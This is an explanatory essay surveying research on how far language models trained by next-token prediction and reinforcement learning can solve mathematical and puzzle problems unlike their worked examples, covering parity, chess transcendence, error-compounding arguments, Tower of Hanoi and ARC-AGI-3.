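Ordinary text also contains many answers without steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of a 50-bit string, which is whether it has an odd or even number of 1s. A quarter of the training examples showed the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After nearly 13 million examples, the model was still no better than guessing at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token.

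The model had in fact learned the steps. At temperature 1 it wrote them out a quarter of the time and got those answers right. The rest of the time it guessed and was right half the time, for an overall accuracy of 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%. At temperature 0 it always gave the short answer. The researchers found that this changed only when about a third of the examples contained steps. This is because the running parity begins with the first bit of the string, and a short answer equals that bit half the time. If a share p of the examples contains steps, then after the model writes that bit, continuing has a weight of p and stopping has a weight of (1 − p)/2. At temperature 0 the model takes the option with the larger weight, so it continues only if p is greater than 1/3.

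Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100% after relatively few further examples. Suppose the model writes many attempts and trains only on those with the right answer. Steps appear in 25 of every 62.5 correct attempts, or 40%, which is already above the threshold. Each round doubles the odds of writing steps, so even if only one example in a thousand contained them at first, about nine rounds would be enough to pass the threshold in this idealised account. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a similar logarithmic bound for a simplified model, and they report the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B on versions of GSM8K and MATH. These results assume that the training text already contains correct steps, even if they are rare. The model didn't have to discover the method, because it had already learned it by imitation and the reward made the model use it.

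### When easy problems replace the steps

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task in which no one supplies the steps during reinforcement learning. The model sees two chains of points joined by arrows and has to name the last point of the chain that contains a given starting point. It can write other points first, but the reward depends only on its final answer. A small transformer could in principle compute parity without writing any steps, if training found the right parameters. For the chain task, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer immediately for chains of every length, so the calculation itself requires written steps.

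If enough of the training problems start near the end of a chain, the model learns to follow the arrows one at a time, and can then do so from any starting point. When the end is one arrow away, a correct step earns the reward at once. If every problem starts far from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training. An untrained model often jumps between the chains, so after a long walk it reaches the right end about half the time, whatever it did at any one step. The proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer that is already slightly biased towards following the arrows forwards.

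Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open language model, using systems of arithmetic equations. They rewarded the model for correct final answers and for using the required format, and tested it on problems of difficulty 15.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
| --- | --- |
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The last row is the most striking because the model never trained on problems as hard as those in the test. A model trained on only the hardest problems stopped improving early, but still solved about half of them. This failure was less complete than the one in the theorem, perhaps because the model had already learned some of the necessary skills from general text. Training on only very easy problems didn't work either.

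### What a finished solution leaves out

A worked solution to the parity problem shows which ten positions matter but not how anyone found them. That makes it easy to learn from, but a learner who has only seen such solutions has never seen a search. Ordinary mathematical solutions also leave out the search. In the coprime exercise that Vatter sets his students, for example, the usual proof begins by pairing consecutive numbers. It leaves out any groupings that someone may have tried first and the reason pairs seemed promising.

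The software engineer Steve Newman focused on this omission in his essay *Process vs. Product*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model. He argued that language models train on finished books and working programs, not on the drafting and debugging that produced them. Someone writing a textbook may stop mid-chapter to rearrange the outline, while a model just adds the next word. He therefore expected models to do badly at work that requires exploration and revision until developers found ways to train them on the process.

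Newman's mathematical example is long multiplication. Schools teach children a procedure instead of showing them a list of products. GPT-4 failed in all ten attempts to multiply 3,523 by 5,573. This is a weak example of a process missing from written text, because many texts explain long multiplication and a worked solution can show every line. Newman also concedes that the way models split numbers into tokens put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. How someone finds a method for solving a problem is a better example, since even a complete solution normally leaves that out.

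Some text does record a search. People post failed attempts on mathematics forums and ask what went wrong, and software projects keep earlier versions of their code. Newman describes a Google tool trained on programmers' sequences of edits instead of their finished programs. Starting from an empty file and predicting one edit at a time, it wrote a working skeleton, then added features and changed earlier parts of the file to fit them. This suggests that a model can learn a process by prediction if the data records it. But the records left out any thinking the programmers did between edits. Newman also gives no comparison with a tool trained on finished code, and the result may not carry over to mathematics. The paths that Abbe and colleagues taught their model are closer to mathematics, but a loop has no dead ends, so those paths never show a search going wrong.

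One way Newman thought he might be wrong was if models became able to talk themselves through a complex task step by step, but he doubted this would happen without training on that kind of task. ChatGPT-5-Thinking did something similar when it abandoned its first proof of Vatter's altered exercise. Newman also described how a system could learn a process that nobody had recorded, by attempting a task many times and learning from its successes, as the Go program AlphaGo did. He worried that success is hard to measure in tasks such as writing a novel. It is much easier to measure in mathematics, at least when a problem has a known answer.

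### When answer-only training should stall

If the sceptical argument is right, models should fail wherever people haven't written solutions. The theorems support a narrower prediction, that training on answers alone should stall on problems that require many dependent steps unless something else provides the training signal that written steps would have given. Easier problems can provide it, and so can a verifier, but only if its verdicts distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

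A verifier that checks only final answers helps little with parity, because it accepts half of all blind guesses. It also fails when success is too rare. If a solution needs 20 correct steps and the model has an even chance at each, only about one attempt in a million earns a reward. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describes this kind of failure, in which ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to guide it towards a valid solution. A verifier that checks each step would restore credit for partly correct solutions.

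A flawed rule usually gets more answers right on school problems than on parity. For example, a solver that multiplies whenever it reads "every" still gets many answers right, as Patel and colleagues found. On such problems, training on answers alone may not stall, and the greater risk is that the model learns a shortcut. The prediction is easiest to test on long problems where shortcuts don't work. It would be wrong if a model learned to solve them from final answers alone, with no easier versions to practise on and no relevant steps in its earlier training text.

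## Can a model trained to predict human text surpass the people who wrote it?

Training a model to predict mathematical solutions that people wrote does not limit it to those people's ability at mathematics. A perfect predictor of the solutions could be more capable than the writers. Real models are far from perfect predictors, however, and they may still stay close to what people have already written.

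### When predicting is harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, disputed the first claim in a 2023 essay. He imagined a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Suppose one line reads "8051, 83, 97". Its author could pick 83 and 97 and multiply them. A model that processes text from left to right receives 8051 first, so it has to factor that number to predict the 83. A computer can multiply primes of several hundred digits instantly, but no publicly known method can factor the product on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

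School exercises have the same asymmetry. A teacher who wants a quadratic equation with neat solutions can start with 3 and 7 and expand (x − 3)(x − 7) into x² − 10x + 21. The pupil has to work backwards, and so does a model that predicts the answer. Yudkowsky also mentions the results sections of scientific papers, where predicting the next number could require knowing how an experiment would turn out. The loss keeps falling as predictions improve, well beyond the point any person could reach.

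We can infer little from that about what a trained model can do. Someone discussing the essay proposed a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move before you choose yours. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games without learning to do that.

Yudkowsky's title calls GPT models predictors and not imitators, and critics objected that this claims more than he shows. His argument establishes that the training task is prediction, but not how the trained model works. One critic added that a model with limited capacity will learn whatever lowers its loss most easily, and that the simplest way to predict a person's systematic mistakes is often to reproduce the faulty process behind them. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the inference that a model trained on human text can't exceed human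 ability, and the list of primes is enough to refute it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the training loss doesn't limit a model to human ability, but he asked how the model does its useful thinking. It might think hard to predict what a person would write, or it might reach good answers by predicting what a person would write, because the reasoning steps it learned from people lead to correct conclusions for the model too. Christiano suggested comparing how well a model predicts the outcome of a news story directly with how well it does by predicting a person's step-by-step reasoning about the outcome. If the second method works better, part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps.

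The evidence on word problems is mixed. Writing out steps helped PaLM a great deal, which suggests that it relied on human steps, but Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't add numbers the way schools teach. Models may well take the sequence of steps from human solutions but do the arithmetic within each step their own way. If so, they should be strongest where people have written their steps down, even though the training loss doesn't limit them to what people have written.

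### How weak chess players trained a stronger one

A model can beat the people it imitates without any cleverness of its own. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next character in records of human chess games. The models never saw a board, and nobody told them the rules. Separate models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of around 1500.

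The improvement depended on the low temperature. At temperature 1, a model that fits its data perfectly plays the average of its k sources:

f(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + ... + f_k(y | x)] / k

Here x is the position, y is a move, and each term on the right is the probability that one player chooses that move. The model's expected result is the average of the players' results, so it can't beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. In effect, the players vote on each move, which makes individual mistakes rarer. If the players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of two blunders 30% of the time, the model blunders in 60% of such positions at temperature 1, but plays the best move about 90% of the time at 0.1.

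The vote mattered most in a few positions. By a chess engine's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the 1000-limit model's average chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but the gain was more than 5 percentage points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake at a critical moment, and that different players make different mistakes.

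This only works if the best move is also the most common one. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers found less variety among the moves in its training games. They also suspect that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player with random errors added, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. In mathematics, arithmetic slips should cancel out because people make them in different places, but if people share a misconception, the most common answer would be wrong.

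Voting also can't supply a method that no author used. If every source gives a move zero probability, the average is zero, and lowering the temperature leaves it at zero. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence of novel solutions that a human expert couldn't devise. But this limit applies to each choice separately, so a model that makes the best-supported choice 40 times in a row can play a game that nobody has played. Similarly, a solution can be new as a whole even if every step is familiar. Most chess positions beyond the opening are also unique, so the models must have generalised from similar positions, and the theory doesn't cover that generalisation.

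Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguished this kind of voting from two other ways a model can surpass its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who wrote about it, which let them control exactly what each expert knew.

| How the model surpasses its sources | What the training text must provide | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
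| Denoising: mistakes cancel | Experts who make different mistakes | With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right |
| Selection: the model follows whoever knows the topic | Experts who write mostly about what they know | With enough experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts, accuracy was nearly perfect |
| Generalisation: the model joins facts that no single expert knew | Many examples of facts being joined | 34% of new combinations right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts |

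The last row is the most relevant to solving new problems, and its result is the weakest. Accuracy on those combinations rose above 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate fact, much as in the experiments of Prystawski and colleagues. But writing that fact down also turns the task into an easier one, because the model then needs only one expert's knowledge at a time. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't capture "skill discovery", which a model would need in order to find a method that is in none of the sources.

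### Do small errors doom long solutions?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that models which write one token at a time are bound to fail on long outputs. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes slides in which he presented this as a mathematical problem. If each step has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, then:

P(all n steps are right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

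If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal error, a model completes 100 steps without one 37% of the time and 200 steps 13% of the time. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate, but the probability of success still falls towards zero as solutions get longer. Brown University (2026) reported that in April 2026 LeCun still saw language models as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence.

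The formula assumes that errors are independent. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Suppose a model makes no errors on 90% of problems and errs on 10% of the steps in the rest. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it solves about 90% of the 100-step problems, because all its errors are in the other 10%.

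The other assumption is that a model can't recover. Suppose instead that a model which has gone wrong has a 20% chance at each later step of noticing and repairing the mistake. The chance that it is on the right track at any given step then settles at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, however long the solution becomes. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but treats the assumptions as an empirical question about trained systems that work with a verifier. ChatGPT-5-Thinking noticed and repaired a flawed start on Vatter's altered exercise. The formula is still a fair warning about models that can't detect their own mistakes, but it is a poor fit for text in general, because a problem usually has many correct solutions and choosing an unexpected word is not an error.

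### A failure that begins in training

LeCun's argument is about what happens when a model writes. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that this argument assumes training has produced an accurate predictor, and they designed a simple task in which training doesn't produce one.

In one task, a graph consists of several chains of numbered points that start from the same centre. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links, the centre and the end of one chain, and has to write the path from the centre to that end. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the end, since only one link leads into each point. Small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, a different type of network, all fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same size they did no better than choosing a chain at random.

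The cause is that next-token training shows the model the correct earlier points while it predicts the next one. Once the model has seen the first point on the path, it can find every later one by looking up the next link. It quickly learns this shortcut, and then only predicting the first point can train it to plan. That prediction requires the whole backward search, and a partly correct search doesn't improve it, much as in the parity task. When given a randomly chosen first point, the models nearly always followed that chain to its end, whether or not it was the right one.

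Reversing the answer, so that the path ran from the end back to the centre, largely fixed the problem, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. Hiding the earlier part of the answer during training also helped on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the models then couldn't fit even the training examples.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that checking and backtracking can't recover a plan from a model that never learned to make one. This seems too strong for their own graphs, because a program could check whether a path ended in the right place and, if not, try others until one did. But if every step offered several choices, this would soon take too long. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the extension to harder planning tasks as a conjecture.

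Written mathematics often has the same order, since a finished proof leaves out the search that led to its opening line. The failure comes from that order, not from prediction itself. If the training text includes the search before the answer, or a model writes its own search first, the model no longer has to predict the opening line without the search behind it.

### How much do current models still owe to imitation?

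The arguments of Yudkowsky and Christiano, the chess experiment and the path-finding task all concern what training by next-token prediction can achieve, so they don't settle what a model can do after reinforcement learning. LeCun's formula covers any system that writes token by token, but it is least convincing for systems that have learned to correct their own errors.

Steven Byrnes (2026), who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that further training with reinforcement learning has changed less than people assume. He accepts that it matters in practice and contributes a lot, but thinks imitation contributes far more. Imitation here includes both the original training on human text and finetuning on solutions that companies commission from experts.

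One of his reasons is that predicting text provides far more information than reinforcement learning. A model learns from every token it predicts, while in reinforcement learning an attempt at a problem may run to thousands of tokens and receive a single right-or-wrong score. He estimates that reinforcement learning could use half of the computing power and supply only 0.01% of the information. He also observes that models' chains of thought are still mostly readable. Rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep them readable, so he would expect them to drift much further from human language if that reward had shaped most of the model.

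He illustrates the comparison with invented numbers, counting each doubling of the chance of success as one bit. Imitation might take a model from random text to a 0.1% chance of completing some task, a gain of 322 bits, and reinforcement learning might then take it from 0.1% to 90%, a gain of about 10 bits. The first gain is so large in great part because it is measured from random text. Most of those 322 bits would go into producing grammatical, relevant sentences, so the total is weak evidence about where the mathematical ability came from. A fairer baseline would be a model that writes fluently but can't do mathematics.

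Commenters raised a related objection, that some bits of information matter far more than others. A better sense of when to abandon an approach takes few bits and helps with nearly every problem, unlike knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for. Others doubted the evidence from readable chains of thought, because human mathematicians also write up unfamiliar ideas in familiar language. Byrnes replied that he was ruling out only a total transformation of the model, not some new ways of thinking.

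The disagreement is clearest on long problems. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps and a base model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice is never. If reinforcement learning raises the chance to 95% per step, the model will succeed 36% of the time. Byrnes uses much the same example to argue that such a model has found no new kind of solution, since it could already take every step. This is a reasonable claim about where the steps came from, but the higher success rate matters more to someone who wants to know which problems the model can solve.

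An earlier post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026), makes a separate argument about models whose parameters no longer change. Byrnes imagines a transformer that watches another program learn the video game Breakout over a million rounds. The transformer might learn to play like that program at a given stage, but with its own parameters frozen, it couldn't reproduce the whole process of improving. Similarly, he thinks a model can imitate someone who has studied a subject for a month, but not the years of learning through which people build an entirely new field. Commenters suggested letting models make discoveries and then retraining them on the results. Byrnes answered that this might work, but the learning would come from the retraining, not from imitation.

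If his position is right, imitation should make models competent where people have left data and concepts to learn from, and reinforcement learning should make them competent where a program can check the results. Much of mathematics meets both conditions, so success there doesn't show which kind of training was responsible. Some people expect automatic checking alone to be enough, even in a domain far from anything humans have thought about. As of July 2026, Byrnes could not recall a language model succeeding in such a domain that way, though he considered the question open. He does accept that a program can build up extensive knowledge without human examples, because AlphaZero did so in chess and Go by playing against itself.

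## How do models do on problems unlike any worked example?

An out-of-distribution problem differs from the training problems in a specified way, such as its length, the combination of skills it needs or the method that solves it. If language models succeed by reproducing familiar solutions, their accuracy should fall as problems become less like the worked examples, and in most published tests it does. But few of these tests use problems for which no relevant solutions exist, and most used models that are now a year or more out of date.

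### Longer multiplications

To multiply 49 by 7 on paper, a pupil works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes the 3 and carries the 6, then works out 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. Longer numbers take more of the same steps, so a pupil who knows the method can multiply numbers of any length, apart from slips. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can do the same. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and ChatGPT got 55%.

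The team then finetuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, which included most of the possible problems up to a certain size. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of those sizes, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. When the team finetuned it on solutions with every step written out, it again did well on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed completely on larger ones. The team also kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, which cost $50,000 without written steps and $40,000 with them, and saw no improvement on larger problems.

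The model seems to have assembled its answers from familiar pieces. Dziri and colleagues searched the training data for the partial calculations behind each test problem, and found them much more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. This is only a correlation, since common partial calculations may also be easier. The model's answers also depended less on its written steps than they should have. The training data had no four-digit by two-digit multiplications, and 82.3% of the model's correct answers to these problems came with at least one mistake in the steps.

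The paper also includes a proof that errors accumulate. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong result turns right again with probability at most c. After many steps, the chance of being right is then at most c/(c + ε). If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, that limit is about 9%. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is tiny because they count only lucky recoveries, so the result doesn't apply to a model that checks its own work.

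The finetuning data contained no multiplications of the larger sizes, although many web pages explain the method. *Efficient numeracy in language models* found that later models do much better if they can write at length.

### Towers of disks and crowded boats

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of n disks of different sizes. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard solution is to move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

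Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to models that write a long chain of thought before they answer, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A program checked every move. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to near zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at about seven or eight disks. Near the collapse, the models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers then put the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, and the models still failed at about the same size.

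Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted mostly by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the test. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a model with 64,000 tokens can list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Some models stopped early and wrote that the pattern continues. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the test counted every attempt as a failure. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They were nearly always right, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm conclusion.

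In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks. They replied that the remaining failures happen long before any limit on length, since the first wrong move with eight disks is typically around move 40. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0 to rule out errors from random sampling, and its accuracy collapsed slightly earlier than before.

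The reply answers the objection about length and also rules out the simple explanation that every move has the same small chance of error. A first mistake at around move 40 implies an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move, and at that rate a model would finish a five-disk tower less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost perfectly, so errors seem to become more frequent as the tower grows. Lawsen's programs show that the models know the algorithm, but a model that only imitates should also write this program well, because it is a textbook program that Shojaee and colleagues think the training data probably contains.

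The most interesting evidence about imitation comes from comparing two puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could carry out the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about four moves in a three-pair River Crossing, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest the reason is that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web. They may be right, but they didn't count them, and the puzzles may also differ in difficulty. Lawsen points out that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are plentiful, so a lack of worked examples can't explain why models fail on its larger versions. All these models date from the middle of 2025 or earlier, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what the models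 of late 2026 can do.

### Harder problems, new combinations and new methods

Problems can be unfamiliar without being long. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 templates from which a program generates math problems and computes their answers. It pairs practice problems with test problems that differ from them in a controlled way.

| What changes | Practice problem | Test problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
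| Difficulty (exploratory) | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular dodecagon |
| Combination of skills (compositional) | Find the highest common factor of 21,385 and 2,961; separately, find the roots of a cubic | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
| Method (transformative) | Count the five-letter words that use at most three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words from three letters, each available n − 1 times |

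The polynomials factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so their greatest common divisor is x² + 1. In the practice problem about words, a solver can get 130 by going through the cases with three, two and one c. That method is impractical for general n, where it is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 practice problems in each setting. This often improved accuracy on harder problems of the same kind. On logic puzzles, where the model began at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the practised difficulty and by 53 at a higher one. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the practised difficulty and by 8 at the higher one. But for highest common factors, training on the first four levels of difficulty left accuracy on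 the fifth at 3%, where it had started.

Training helped much less on problems that combined two practised skills. It raised accuracy on one geometry skill by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but combined problems usually gained about 6 points or less, and those that joined common factors with polynomial roots gained nothing. The largest gains, 7.5 and 15 points, came from pairs of closely related skills. When the test required a new method, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. On unconventional problems about the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% to 40% after the model was trained on conventional ones.

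Sun and colleagues describe these as failures to combine skills that the model had mastered. That is too strong for some pairs of skills, because accuracy on one of the practised skills rose only from 6% to 22%, and a model that fails at a part will usually fail at the whole. The matrix result is more convincing, because practising a familiar method made the model worse at problems it had been able to solve. The new combinations were absent from the practice problems, but the text Qwen had learned from earlier may have included them, since finding a common divisor of two polynomials, for example, is a standard exercise.

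The team also tested four leading models from early 2025 without further training, and their accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems became more complex. The models could do more of the steps than their scores suggest, and failed partly because of how they worked. On matrix problems, calculation made up about 65% of DeepSeek-R1's failed solutions at the lowest level of complexity and under 40% at the seventh. Guesses increasingly filled the rest, although the model's calculations were becoming more accurate. About 38% of the wrong responses to the easiest problems reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

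### Solving the steps but not the problem

A model might fail because it can't do a step, because it doesn't know which steps to take, or because it can't put the results together. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tried to separate these causes. For each of 354 competition-style problems, a stronger model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote a list of intermediate goals and their answers. The researchers tested six open models on each goal alone, then on the whole problem with no help, with the list of goals, and with both the goals and their answers. A model passed a test if at least one of its eight attempts was correct.

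| Model | Solved without help | Solved with or without help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.4% | 51.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.5% | 60.5% |

Each model had problems where it reached every intermediate goal separately but failed the full problem even when given all the intermediate answers. These made up 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model. The researchers call this the composition gap, and it still covered 24% to 37% of the problems after they removed apparent grading errors. On one problem, Qwen3-8B reached both intermediate goals in all eight attempts but failed the full problem all eight times when given both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts.

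These percentages are higher than they would be for ordinary problems. The team chose problems that Qwen3-8B-Base had failed as a whole but whose parts it could solve, so the collection was bound to show a large gap, at least for that model. One success in eight is also a low standard, since a model with a 10% chance of solving a step on each try passes 57% of the time. The roadmap also leaves out the last step, which combines the intermediate results, because its answer would give away the solution. The title therefore overstates the finding a little, because the models solved every step except the last, which may be the hardest.

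The gap is still informative because roadmaps helped more when they matched the problem. Of 38 recent AIME problems that Qwen3-8B had failed, it solved 17 with the right roadmap and 5 with a roadmap for some other problem. Knowing which steps to take helped a lot, even though the model could already do many of them. Published solutions exist for these problems, so the failures can't come from a complete absence of worked examples. None of the six models is among the strongest as of September 2026, so the study doesn't show how large the gap is for the strongest models.

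### Small models with known training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on strings of letters, so that they could be certain a combination of operations was absent from the training text. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem asks for two operations in a row, and the worked solution shows the string after each.

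A model was right every time on combinations from its training data. The researchers then trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice, so ABCD should become BCDA and then CDAB. The model always wrote the intermediate string correctly but got the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. No training example had two moves in a row. A model that had learned to follow the most similar pattern would write BCDA and then replace the letters, which gives OPQN.

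In another test, a model trained only to replace the letters in a string and then move one was asked to move the letter first. It wrote the intermediate string for the order it was trained on, which was the wrong step, but its final answers were all correct because the order doesn't change the result. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem:

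test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training data

B is the largest possible loss on one problem, and Δ measures how much the distribution of test problems differs from that of the training problems, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The theorem guarantees good results on familiar problems, but it doesn't imply bad results on unfamiliar ones. At Δ = 1, its upper limit on the error is above 2B, which holds for any model because no error can exceed B. Minerva got most sums of 10-digit numbers right, even though they had almost no overlap with its training text.

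Experiments on small models can show that a certain kind of training isn't enough. Here, next-token prediction on correct written steps failed to produce a rule that works in a new combination, and neither hidden contamination nor missing data can explain the failure. But such experiments leave open what happens after training on much more varied text. A model trained on only three combinations of two operations has little need to learn to apply each operation separately. Ye and colleagues trained networks on far more varied combinations, and those networks solved longer problems than any in their training data.

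The model also quickly learned the missing combination when about 15 in every 100,000 finetuning examples showed it. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of how much models depend on similar examples. That is fair, but the result also suggests that the model already had most of what it needed. They found similar trends in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and after finetuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the same kind of data. Before finetuning, those two models gave random answers, so they apparently hadn't learned the notation. Explaining both operations in plain English and asking a current model for the new combination would be a different test.

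### Base 9 and other rare conventions

A model could also fail because a problem uses a familiar procedure under unfamiliar rules. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. To add 36 and 25, we first add 6 and 5 to get eleven, which is one nine and two ones, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 62, while in base 10 it would be 61. The procedure is the same in both bases, except that we carry at nine instead of ten.

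In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 such pairs of tasks. One used a fictional programming language called ThonPy, identical to Python except that it counts the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. Others changed the starting positions of chess pieces, the tuning of a guitar or the directions on a map. For each task, the team also checked whether the model could apply the new rule to a simple question. In base 9, for instance, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 28 is 30, so answering correctly requires carrying at the right point.

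GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 did consistently and substantially worse under the altered rules than under the usual ones, but still better than chance on most tasks. Wu and colleagues infer that the models have some general skill but also rely on procedures that only work under the usual conditions. The arithmetic results fit a later finding by Anthropic researchers that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses stored facts about last digits when it adds. For example, the stored fact that 6 + 5 ends in 1 gives the wrong digit in base 9.

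People would also make more mistakes in base 9, at least without practice, so a drop in accuracy doesn't distinguish models from human solvers. More importantly, worked examples were scarce here but not absent. Wu and colleagues say that base-9 addition is not a new idea, and programmers already use languages that count from 1, such as MATLAB and R. The models tested were the leading ones of 2023, so the size of the drop is out of date.

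*Embers of Autoregression* offers a way to think about such results. It explains a model's behaviour by the problem the model had to solve in training, which was to predict the next word in a particular body of text, using a particular design of network. Most of the paper is about the shortcomings that follow from this, but it also points out that the same view makes the successes more impressive. For example, models can carry out, though imperfectly, the cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places, which is the letter replacement that Zhao and colleagues used. That is remarkable for a system trained to predict words.

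### Games without instructions

Unlike the tasks so far, ARC-AGI-3, a collection of visual games from the ARC Prize Foundation, doesn't state its rules. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, chooses an action, sees what changes, and has to work out the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, which recombine its rules into harder puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, the organisers keep 55 for their own evaluations, and another 55 are for competitions.

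*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, reports that people can solve all of the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The best score was 0.50%. These results seemed to strongly support the prediction that models fail without solutions to learn from.

But a low score can mean either that a system never works out the rules or that it works them out slowly. As *VISTA* (2026) explains, the benchmark compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took on their first try. If people took h actions on a level and the system took a, the level earns (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, weighted from 1 to 5, a system that completes only the first three can score at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as people did on those levels, its score falls to 10%.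 A system could complete every level and still score 0.5% by taking 14 times as many actions as people did.

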